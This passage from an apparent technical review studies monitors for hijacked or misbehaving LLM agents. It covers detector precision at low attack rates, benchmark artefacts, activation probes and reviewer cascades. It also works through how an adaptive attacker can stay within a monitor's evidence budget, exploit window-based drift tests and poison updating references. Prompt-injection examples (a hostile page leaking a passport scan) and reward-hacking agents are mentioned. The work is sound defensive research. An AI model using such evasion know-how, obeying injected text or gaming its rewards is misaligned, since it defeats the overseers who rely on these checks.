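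Two of the monitors already described would do about as badly at a 2% base rate. Fewer than 3% of the alarms from Mishra and colleagues' drift signal would be real. About 6% of the alarms from Dubey's statistical monitor would be real on one set of runs, but on AFTraj-2K the monitor did no better than picking runs at random.

### Test sets with too many attacks

Trained detectors have the same problem, but the usual tests don't reveal it. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents, found through targeted searches up to September 2026. In test sets that contained both normal sessions and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only four reported a measure that covers all thresholds, such as the AUROC. Six did not test on data from a second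 benchmark or source.

DriftNet's test set was 45% attacks. At that rate, if a monitor catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of non-attacks, 94% of its alarms are real attacks. In a company where 2% of sessions are attacked, 27% of the same monitor's alarms are real.

Abbasi and colleagues then tested detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 simulated agent sessions by Pinjari and Saint-Germain. About a quarter of the clean test sessions were *hard negatives*, harmless sessions that resemble attacks. Three detectors used only the agent's behaviour. The first was a logistic regression on ten features, such as the number of steps and the length of tool results. The second added counts of how often the agent called each tool. The third was a small recurrent network that took the ordered tool calls as input. A fourth detector used the words in the session.

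The researchers also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt Meta released for having a language model review an agent's actions. The model reads the original request and the actions so far, but not the tool results, and judges whether the newest action serves some purpose other than the user's. It flags a session if any action fails this check, whereas the researchers set the other detectors' thresholds to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data.

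| Detector | AUROC | Attacks detected | Clean sessions flagged | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Words | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% (at least 77%) |
| Reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

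Despite its AUROC of 0.879, the detector would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one. Its precision was 11.7% when all the clean sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard negatives. With the original mix of both, precision would be 0.4% if one session in 1,000 were attacked.

Abbasi and colleagues found that the word detector, the apparent exception, had learned how the data were made. Each category of session came from its own template. For instance, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary clean training sessions and in fewer than 5% of attacked ones.

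### Unfamiliar tools reverse the ranking

An agent's tools change over time, and a detector may not have been trained on the new ones. To measure the effect, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of a growing share of the tools at test time and changed nothing else in the sessions.

When every tool was familiar, the recurrent network was the best of the three action-based detectors, with an AUROC of 0.936, followed by the detector with tool counts at 0.879 and the one that used behaviour alone at 0.830. Hiding every tool reversed this order. The recurrent network fell to 0.674 and the detector with tool counts to 0.787, while the behavioural detector stayed at 0.830 because it doesn't use tool names. The rankings crossed when between 48% and 78% of tool calls went to familiar tools.

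The recurrent network had a special input for "unknown tool", but no training session contained one, so it never learned how to handle that input and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. When the researchers replaced 20% of the tool names in training with "unknown", the network's AUROC with every tool hidden was 0.794 and its false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%. Its performance on familiar tools did not drop.

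A trained detector's alarm threshold can fail on new subject areas even when the detector still ranks sessions well. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt DriftNet's design, which uses text embeddings of each step, and tested it on subject areas left out of its training. Its AUROCs were between 0.90 and 0.96. But in the medical, coding and web sessions its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%, at least three times the limit calculated above, and it detected only 35% of attacks in banking and 62% in email.

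### From one benchmark to another

In the hardest test, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and applied them to recorded runs from a different benchmark, AgentDojo. An attack had succeeded in 2,294 of these runs, and the other 392 had no attack. Every detector scored at chance level, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52.

The AgentDojo runs can be classified, since the same designs reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996 when the researchers trained them on other AgentDojo tasks. These figures also warrant some scepticism, because a fixed rule that looks for five phrases from the benchmark's attacks reaches 0.998. A detector can therefore do very well by recognising the benchmark's standard attack text.

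The language-model reviewer did transfer, with no training on either benchmark. With Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo and caught 90% of the hijacked runs, but it also flagged 17.3% of the clean ones. At a 2% base rate, only 9.6% of its alarms would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of clean runs, for a precision of 32%, but the same reviewer's precision on AgentDrift was only 5.4%. Meta had evaluated the reviewer's prompt on AgentDojo before releasing it, which may make the AgentDojo results somewhat optimistic.

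For the Lisbon agent, such a reviewer would work much like a check on who asked for each action. It would probably catch the passport email, but it would accept the beach holiday unless its prompt also included the company's rules.

Abbasi and colleagues didn't run a drift test on these sessions, so we don't know how one would have ranked. Their study does show that training on labelled attacks doesn't guarantee a usable alarm.

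### An AUROC of 0.92 and no detections

Activation probes can score well on average and still be useless at the threshold an operator needs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested them on an AgentDojo agent running on Qwen2.5-7B. After the agent read an injected instruction, the probes used the agent's activations to predict whether it would carry the instruction out. The agent attempted each case ten times, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case.

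One monitor averaged activations over the whole input and had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. Gao then used separate clean cases to set a threshold meant to keep false alarms to at most 5%. At that threshold, the monitor detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every attack at a strict threshold, because AUROC averages over all pairs of clean and attacked sessions, while a strict threshold depends only on the highest clean scores. Suppose that 6% of clean sessions score above every attack and the other 94% score below every attack. The AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold that allows only 5% false alarms is higher than every attack's score.

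Establishing a low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of clean data. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%, Gao needs at least 59 independent clean cases, the same minimum as for Şenol's groups of dialogues. On a second benchmark, ST-WebAgentBench, a monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao set no threshold because only 23 independent clean cases were available for calibration. By the same calculation, a limit of 1.6% requires at least 186 independent clean sessions, and a limit of 0.08% requires more than 3,700.

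These were small tests of one layer of an old 7-billion-parameter model, and Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors generally fail. On two other datasets, adding activations to text-based features improved detection at low false-alarm rates.

### Monitors in working systems

Companies that run monitors on real traffic mostly combine a cheap trained probe with a more expensive reviewer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes Google built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations while it processes a prompt. The best ones were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

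Long prompts were the main difficulty. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts raised costs more than tenfold. Since averaging over tokens dilutes a harmful request inside a long document, Kramár and colleagues built probes that use the highest score of any token or short window of tokens. This improved results on long prompts, but they write that their work doesn't fully solve multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, and agent sessions are both long and multi-turn.

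They also built a *cascade* with two thresholds. The system clears a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between. With false alarms weighted most heavily, one such cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini.

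*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI trained for long agent sessions, using about a million labelled chunks. A chunk is a single request, action or explanation. The probe is a small recurrent network that scores every token while the company's model, Beam, is working. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of benign sessions, it detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set and flagged 5.4% of benign sessions. Kimi K3, used as a text classifier, detected 72.7% of the harmful chunks.

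On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source, the same threshold flagged 0.56%. This difference in false-alarm rates matters a great deal when attacks are rare. If 2% of sessions were attacked and a probe detected 90% of those, 25% of the sessions it flagged would be attacked ones at the first false-alarm rate, and 77% at the second.

The probe did less well on isolated requests. Alfano and colleagues tested it with a stricter threshold on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless questions about security. It caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%. If 2% of requests were harmful, about 41% of the probe's alarms would be real, compared with 90% of Kimi K3's. Kimi K3's figure is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm, but even at the top of the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate,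 about 61% of its alarms would be real.

Probes can also target an agent's own misconduct. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire found a direction in activation space that accompanies *reward hacking* and built probes to detect this behaviour. A model is reward hacking when it satisfies the measure of success without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by copying a remembered answer. Goodfire reports that the probes catch cases that language models miss when reading the agent's written reasoning.

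Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks, so rarity isn't a problem in that setting. At a base rate of 50%, a monitor that catches 90% of hacking runs and falsely flags 5% of the others has a precision of 95%. Good results there don't carry over to an office agent that meets a hostile page once in 50 or 1,000 sessions.

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers OpenAI uses to monitor its internal traffic: activation probes, a model that reviews the session, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

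Adding a second layer of review can raise precision when attacks are rare. Suppose a probe detects 90% of attacks and flags 5% of clean sessions, and a reviewer with the same error rates reads only what the probe flags. If their errors are independent, together they detect 81% of attacks and flag 0.25% of clean sessions. If 2% of sessions are attacks, precision rises from 27% to 87%, and the reviewer reads only 67 sessions in 1,000. In practice their errors will often coincide, because a clean session that the probe flags may look suspicious to the reviewer too, so the real gain is smaller.

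Reviewers may also become less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that it is now common to use a language model to monitor an agent's actions, written reasoning or both. When they tested frontier models for the UK government, many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the team expected. That is a reason to keep some signals that don't depend on what the agent writes.

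### A drift test as a check on a trained monitor

A drift test could warn an operator that a trained detector is working outside the conditions in which its error rates were measured. For this purpose, it is useful that the test responds to harmless changes of subject. If employees start using the travel agent for expense reports, the detector's threshold may no longer be right, even though there has been no attack. The operator can also pool thousands of sessions, so the test doesn't need to reach a decision within 50 steps.

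Gao checked the detector's own scores for drift. For one probe, the threshold was the fifth-highest score among 100 clean calibration cases. If the 75 test cases with safe attempts had come from the same distribution, about 5% of them, or 3.7 on average, would have exceeded the threshold. Instead 14 did (18.7%), although the threshold was supposed to guarantee at most 10%. The probability of 14 or more by chance was about 0.2%, so conditions had evidently changed.

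That check requires knowing which cases are safe, and the operator doesn't know this in live traffic. But when attacks are rare, nearly all alarms from a weak detector are false, so the overall alarm rate is a fair substitute for the false alarm rate. A sudden rise in alarms would mean either a wave of attacks or inputs that the detector can't classify reliably, and either is worth investigating.

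A steady alarm rate is poor evidence that a detector still works. The detector with tool counts in the study by Abbasi and colleagues would flag about 20% of AgentDrift sessions if 2% contained attacks. On AgentDojo it flagged 22.4% of clean runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones, so the alarm rate would rise only from 20% to 22% even though the detector could no longer tell attacks from clean runs. To notice the change, the operator would have to look at the inputs, where only 7.5% of AgentDojo's tool calls went to tools the detector knew. A simple count of unfamiliar tools would reveal this without embeddings or a kernel test.

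Input tests can also raise alarms about changes that don't make a detector less accurate. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on 35 new tasks that used familiar tools and found no clear change in AUROC. A drift test on text embeddings might well respond to new tasks like these, and the operator would then have to label some sessions to find out whether accuracy had fallen.

Resetting the threshold without labels only partly fixes the problem. In tests on unfamiliar subject areas, Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled sessions to choose a threshold that restored the original alarm rate. The detector with tool counts then flagged 22% to 31% of clean sessions, down from between 50% and 72%. But at a 2% base rate, the recurrent network's detection rate dropped to between 12% and 27%. Resetting the threshold changes the number of alarms but not how the detector ranks sessions, so many of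 the remaining alarms may be on clean sessions.

These studies leave the value of such warnings mostly untested. Leong measured how quickly a drift test notices a change in a safety classifier's scores, but not whether the classifier had become less accurate. Gao measured a threshold's failure directly from labelled cases, after the fact. Neither measured how often a drift alarm on live traffic coincides with a real decline in a detector's performance, which an operator would need to know before relying on the alarm.

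### A drift test as a cheap filter

Drift tests could also select which sessions an expensive reviewer reads. Suppose a drift test flags 20% of clean sessions and 60% of attacked ones. At a 2% base rate, the reviewer then reads about 21% of sessions, which cuts the cost of review by almost four-fifths, but never sees 40% of the attacks. A random 21% of sessions would include about 21% of attacks, so the drift test sends the reviewer about three times as many attacks as random selection would.

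The comparison again depends on the ratio $d/f$. It was 1.4 for Mishra and colleagues' drift signal, barely better than a random sample, and 3.2 for Dubey's statistical monitor in the better of the two cases above. Abbasi and colleagues' recurrent network reached 15 on familiar tools. These figures come from different data, so they are only a rough guide, but a drift test would have to improve a lot to match a trained filter on the kinds of attack the filter was trained to detect.

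A drift test also has no clear compute advantage over a trained probe. A drift test on activations uses the same vectors as the probe, and Gao found that capturing them slowed the model by less than 0.1%. A drift test on text embeddings needs an additional encoder, but deployers can run it without access to the model's internals.

Kramár and colleagues measured how much compute a lightweight filter saves, but their filter was a trained probe. None of the studies discussed here measures this for a drift test. A drift test would be most useful against attacks that nobody has labelled, but its detection rate is also hardest to estimate for those attacks.

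Using the drift test to clear sessions is risky in the gradual version of the Lisbon trip. The employee's requests stay close to ordinary travel planning, so the test would probably clear the session and the reviewer would never see the split bill. The company could instead let the drift test add sessions to the review queue without removing any that the trained probe has flagged. With the figures above, the drift test would send up to 208 per 1,000 sessions to review, some of which the probe would have sent anyway.

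Conf-Guard's results give some support for combining a trained classifier with a measure of distance from harmless examples. Its score also has other components, so the distance may account for only part of the improvement.

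## What can an attacker who adapts to the test keep hidden?

An attacker who adapts to a drift test can hide any shift small enough to pass for ordinary variation, and any harm that looks like ordinary work in the monitor's representation. An *adaptive attacker* knows or guesses how the monitor works and chooses inputs to avoid detection. In the Lisbon example, this could be the employee, who has seen many normal sessions and can guess what the company measures. Statistical theory limits how far such an attacker can move the monitor's numbers undetected, but not directly how much damage the attacker can do.

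### A budget of evidence

Suppose that a monitor tracks one score per step, and that normal scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. An attack raises the mean score at step $t$ by $\delta_t$. Over $n$ steps, the KL divergence between the attacked session and a normal one is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\delta_t^2.$$

This total limits every possible test, even one designed by someone who knows the attack exactly. If $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $\beta$ the share of attacks missed, *Pinsker's inequality* gives

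$$\alpha + \beta \geq 1 - \sqrt{D/2}.$$

If a monitor flags sessions at random, its false-alarm and miss rates sum to 1. If $D$ stays at 0.1 nats, the sum is at least 0.78, so a monitor that flags 5% of clean sessions can catch at most 27% of attacks. For normally distributed scores, the exact minimum is 0.82, and the best test catches only 12% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

The same budget limits the total shift. Since the squared shifts add up to $2D$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

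$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\delta_t \leq \sqrt{n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\delta_t^2} = \sqrt{2Dn}.$$

For 50 steps and 0.1 nats, this is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 standard deviations.

| Steps | Largest total shift at 0.1 nats | Average shift per step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 0.063 |
| 200 | 6.3 | 0.032 |
| 800 | 12.6 | 0.016 |

The total shift an attacker can hide grows with the square root of the session's length. In a session four times as long, the attacker can hide twice as much in total, but only half as much at each step.

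An attacker who accepts a higher risk of detection can make a larger shift. At 2 nats, the total shift over 50 steps can reach 14 standard deviations, but the best test then catches 64% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. An attacker can also hide a larger steady shift when the steps are positively correlated.

The operator can tighten the limit by linking sessions. If one employee steers ten sessions and the monitor tests each one separately, the hidden shifts can total as much as 32 standard deviations. If it tests all 500 steps together, the same 0.1 nats limits the total to 10 standard deviations. Pooling the sessions of many employees would instead dilute the evidence against any one of them.

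Radio engineers know this result as the *square-root law* of covert communication, in which a sender hides a signal in noise. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) proves that the number of bits a sender can hide in $n$ uses of a noisy channel grows with $\sqrt{n}$ if the listener's two error rates must sum to at least $1-\varepsilon$. Like the calculation above, *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) turns a limit on KL divergence into a limit on a sum of squares, then applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

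The 2012 proof also requires the sender to know a lower bound on the listener's noise. Without knowing one, the sender has to make the hidden message grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. Similarly, an outsider who plants a hostile web page may have little idea how much a company's normal sessions vary, but an employee who runs those sessions every week has a fair idea.

### Why a small shift can do a lot of harm

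A shift of 3.2 standard deviations does not correspond to a fixed amount of money lost or number of documents stolen. An employee who switches to an expense report may cause a larger shift within two steps without doing any harm. If the agent often mails passport scans to hotels, mailing one to a thief may barely move the score.

What matters is how far harmful and ordinary steps overlap in the chosen representation. Suppose that ordinary steps score 0 on average and harmful ones score $d$, both with variance 1, and that a random share $\varepsilon$ of the steps is harmful. The scores then follow the mixture

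$$(1-\varepsilon)\,N(0,1) + \varepsilon\,N(d,1).$$

A numerical calculation gives the average number of harmful steps in a 50-step session that keeps the total at 0.1 nats.

| Distance $d$ between harmful and ordinary steps | Harmful steps within the budget |
|---|---|
| 0 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 |

The hostile hotel page affects about two steps, which is within the budget at a distance of 1 but over it at a distance of 2. If the distributions overlap completely, every step can be harmful and no test on that score will detect it, however long the session lasts.

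Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, call the extreme case *data nullification*. An attacker learns enough about the legitimate data to imitate it perfectly, so retraining a classifier on the same features can't help. The defender has to re-examine the samples and find new features.

How much the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap depends on the representation. Leong tested 22 harmful prompts that had been altered to fool one safety classifier. That classifier scored them about the same as harmless prompts, so a drift test on its scores had almost nothing to detect. Llama Guard, which the alterations had not targeted, gave them an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for the harmless reference. Even on Llama Guard's scores, the KS monitor raised a valid alarm in only 14 of 40 runs, probably because there were so few prompts.

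To find out what an attacker could hide, an operator should therefore collect harmful sessions that use ordinary vocabulary, such as the one with the split hotel bill, and measure how well the representation separates them from harmless sessions.

### How many bad events can occur before an alarm?

The divergence budget describes an attacker who wants to remain undetected. Some attackers accept an alarm at the end if they have done enough by then. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves a limit for this case that also grows with the square root of the length, apart from a logarithmic factor.

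Singh's monitor counts bad events, such as security violations, and compares the count with a reference rate $p_0$. It averages the likelihood ratios for $H$ possible higher rates, where $H$ is the planned number of steps or tasks. When the average reaches $1/\alpha$, the operator permanently shuts the agent down. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$ if the normal rate never exceeds $p_0$. If $K$ events have occurred by the time $T$ at which the session ends or the alarm sounds, then for $H \geq 8$

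$$K - p_0T \leq \sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\left(\ln\frac{H}{\alpha} + \frac{1-p_0}{4p_0}\right)} + 1.$$

This holds for every sequence of events, even if the attacker sees the monitor's current value before each move.

For $H = 100$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and a reference rate of 22.5%, the bound is 21.6 excess events, and Singh calculated that an optimal attacker could expect at most 13.7. With a reference rate of 45%, the bound was 20.9 and the optimum was 14.5. Doubling the length raised the optimum at the 22.5% rate to about 19.8. This is an increase by a factor of 1.44, close to the $\sqrt{2}$ that a square-root law predicts.

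A monitor tuned to a single attack rate does much worse. If the reference rate is 22.5%, a test designed to detect a rate of 88% loses evidence on average whenever the true rate is below about 58%. An attacker who stays just below that level can hide an excess that grows in proportion to the length of the run. The optimal attacker could expect 35.2 excess events in 100 against this monitor. A CUSUM tuned to too large a shift has the same weakness.

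Singh then tested the monitors on live agents in AgentDojo's simulated environment, in 48 matched runs of 24 tasks. The attacker knew the rule and saw the current statistic. The averaging monitor reduced security violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per run and raised no alarms in 48 runs without an attack. But it also shut down 45 of the 48 attacked runs, so the agents carried out only 12.2 of the 24 tasks on average. Violations per executed task therefore fell less sharply, from 0.50 to 0.31.

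The guarantee is of limited use in the Lisbon session, where even one mailed passport scan is too many. For 50 steps and a reference rate of 22.5%, the bound allows about 15 excess events on top of the 11 expected. The monitor also needs a trustworthy record of whether each event was bad, but a drift test uses only vectors. The reference rate may also be too high. If 20 clean runs contain no violations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 16.8%. An operator who used that as the reference would tolerate about 17 violations in 100 tasks before counting any as excess.

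Singh also proves that no test can protect against an attack that starts after testing ends, if the agent behaves exactly like an unattacked one until then. A monitor therefore has to keep running even after a session has looked normal for 30 steps.

### Changes that cancel out within a window

The limits described so far come from too little evidence, but some drift tests also have blind spots that would remain even with unlimited data. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) analyses detectors that compare two windows of data, as most drift detectors do. These detectors compare the average distribution in each window, so they miss changes within the windows if the averages are equal for every pair they compare.

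Detectors with two sliding windows and detectors with a frozen reference provably miss some changes, because the two averages they compare are identical. A more sensitive distance measure therefore doesn't help. In theory, a detector whose reference grows to include all past data can miss only changes that occur during the initial reference period.

A drift test also misses changes that its statistic doesn't measure. Hinder and colleagues point out that a KS test applied separately to each feature ignores changes in the correlation between features. For example, high hotel prices might start to coincide with repeated bookings while prices and the number of bookings each keep their usual distribution.

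In simulations with streams of 1,000 points and an MMD test, the results matched the theory in all but one case. A detector with a reference of 100 points missed a recurring change that one with 150 points detected in at least 90% of runs. This suggests running several detectors with different windows, because a change would then have to go undetected by all of them at once. Detectors that search for changes inside a single window don't have this weakness.

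The proof shows that a two-window test can miss some drifts however long it runs. It is weaker evidence about real attacks, because Hinder and colleagues warn that these hidden drifts may be numerically unstable, and an attacker who steers an agent through ordinary requests has only rough control over its vectors. In a 50-step session, having too little data is probably a bigger problem than hidden drifts.

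### References that learn from the attacker

An updating reference has another weakness, because the attacker's own steps enter it. Researchers studied this *poisoning* in network security long before language-model agents existed. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, consider a detector that accepts a point if it lies within a distance $r$ of the reference average $c$, then uses that point to update the average. If the reference behaves like a moving average of $n$ points, an accepted point $x$ changes it to

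$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x-c).$$

The average therefore moves by at most $r/n$ per point, so the number of points needed to shift it by $k$ times the acceptance distance grows only linearly with the shift, and is at least $nk$. If the detector keeps every point, each new one moves the average less than the one before, and the number needed grows exponentially, to roughly $n(e^k-1)$. Starting from 30 reference steps, a shift of three acceptance distances takes at least 90 points with limited memory and about 570 with unlimited memory. But unlimited memory also makes the detector slow to accept legitimate changes.

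A better protection is to limit the attacker's share of the data. Suppose that a fraction $\nu$ of the points comes from the attacker and that the rest stay around their usual average. The normal points keep pulling the reference back, and in the simplest case it settles at most

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

acceptance distances from where it started. For a share of 5%, this is about 0.05. Kloft and Laskov prove that a cap on the attacker's share, or on the false alarms that the attack causes, strictly bounds the attacker's gain. They confirmed their bounds on real web traffic.

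A reference that updates from the current Lisbon session has no such protection, because the employee influences every step. One employee would barely change a reference built from many employees' sessions.

Attackers can also exploit how a detector reacts to an alarm. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) point out that false data can make a system adapt to a change that never happened, or delay its response to a real one. They write that existing detectors cannot tell real drift from adversarial drift. They built a detector that learns the structure of the stream while reducing the influence of corrupted points. This detector would probably help less against the employee, whose individual requests all look plausible.

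### Frozen references and cumulative tests

With a frozen reference and a cumulative test, small shifts add up over the session, which can make them much easier to detect. Suppose an attack shifts every score by half a standard deviation for 50 steps. A monitor that flags any single score above 3 catches 27% of these sessions and raises a false alarm in 6.5% of clean ones. A test on the sum of all 50 scores catches 98% at the same false-alarm rate. But the divergence budget still applies, and the sum is complete only at the end, after the agent has acted.

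A frozen reference still needs to be renewed between sessions, and Leong recommends a rolling reference for long deployments where harmless traffic gradually changes. The work on poisoning suggests that the new records should come from many users, with a limit on how much each user can contribute.

### A second representation

An attacker who has adapted to one representation may still stand out in another. In terms of KL divergence, adding a second score $Y$ to the first score $X$ can never reduce the available evidence:

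$$D(X,Y) = D(X) + D(Y \mid X).$$

If the attacker keeps the first score within 0.1 nats but shifts an independent second score by half a standard deviation for 20 steps, the second score adds 2.5 nats. A test on the sum of the second score over those steps would catch 72% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate.

Leong tested this idea with pairs of safety classifiers. An attack optimised against a fine-tuned DeBERTa produced 49 prompts that the model scored as safe. The monitor raised an alarm if the gap between DeBERTa's score and a second classifier's score was larger than the gap for 95% of clean inputs. It caught 37 of the 49 prompts (75.5%) with Llama Guard as the second classifier, 46 (93.9%) with Text-Moderation, and 48 with both.

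The pair with Llama Guard flagged only 12% of prompts with random text of the same length attached, so the disagreement was not just a reaction to gibberish. Leong found no clear advantage to a second model with a different architecture. The best partner, Text-Moderation, has the same architecture as DeBERTa but was trained differently.

These rates apply only to an attacker who targeted one classifier. In Leong's tests, an attacker who knew about the second model and could optimise against both sometimes succeeded. Results also varied between pairs of models. Disagreement is nearly useless when both classifiers already recognise the harm, but then the first can block the prompt by itself. Each added classifier also brings more false alarms, and with thresholds at the 95th percentile, two added classifiers may flag up to 10% of clean inputs.

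Secrecy can make the second representation harder to target. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) notes that an attacker can copy a deterministic, public monitor exactly, so whatever passes the copy also passes the original. The paper proposes a monitor that depends on a secret key, which is safer than hoping nobody discovers which test the company uses. Kloft and Laskov recommend assuming that an attacker knows the algorithm. They also assume the attacker knows the trained model, since anyone who can observe similar traffic can approximate it.

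For the Lisbon agent, a second text encoder may add little because both would register ordinary travel vocabulary. A score based on payments, recipients or approvals would be more useful.

### Limits on what the agent may do

The surest way to reduce hidden harm is to restrict what the agent can do. If the mail tool sends attachments only to approved addresses, the hostile page can't obtain the passport scan through that tool, even if the monitor can't tell harmful emails from ordinary ones by their embeddings.

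Limits also let the company calculate how much a detection delay could cost. If the agent can make one charge of up to €150 per step, a delay of 20 steps could cost €3,000. A limit of €500 for the whole session caps the loss at €500, even if the alarm never sounds. The monitor then only has to deal with the harm that the limits still allow.

Restrictions make the agent less useful. A legitimate hotel may not be on the approved list, and a long trip may cost more than €500. The company can require human approval for such cases, which works best for actions that are rare or hard to reverse. It should limit totals as well as single actions, so that the agent can't get round the limits by splitting a bill.
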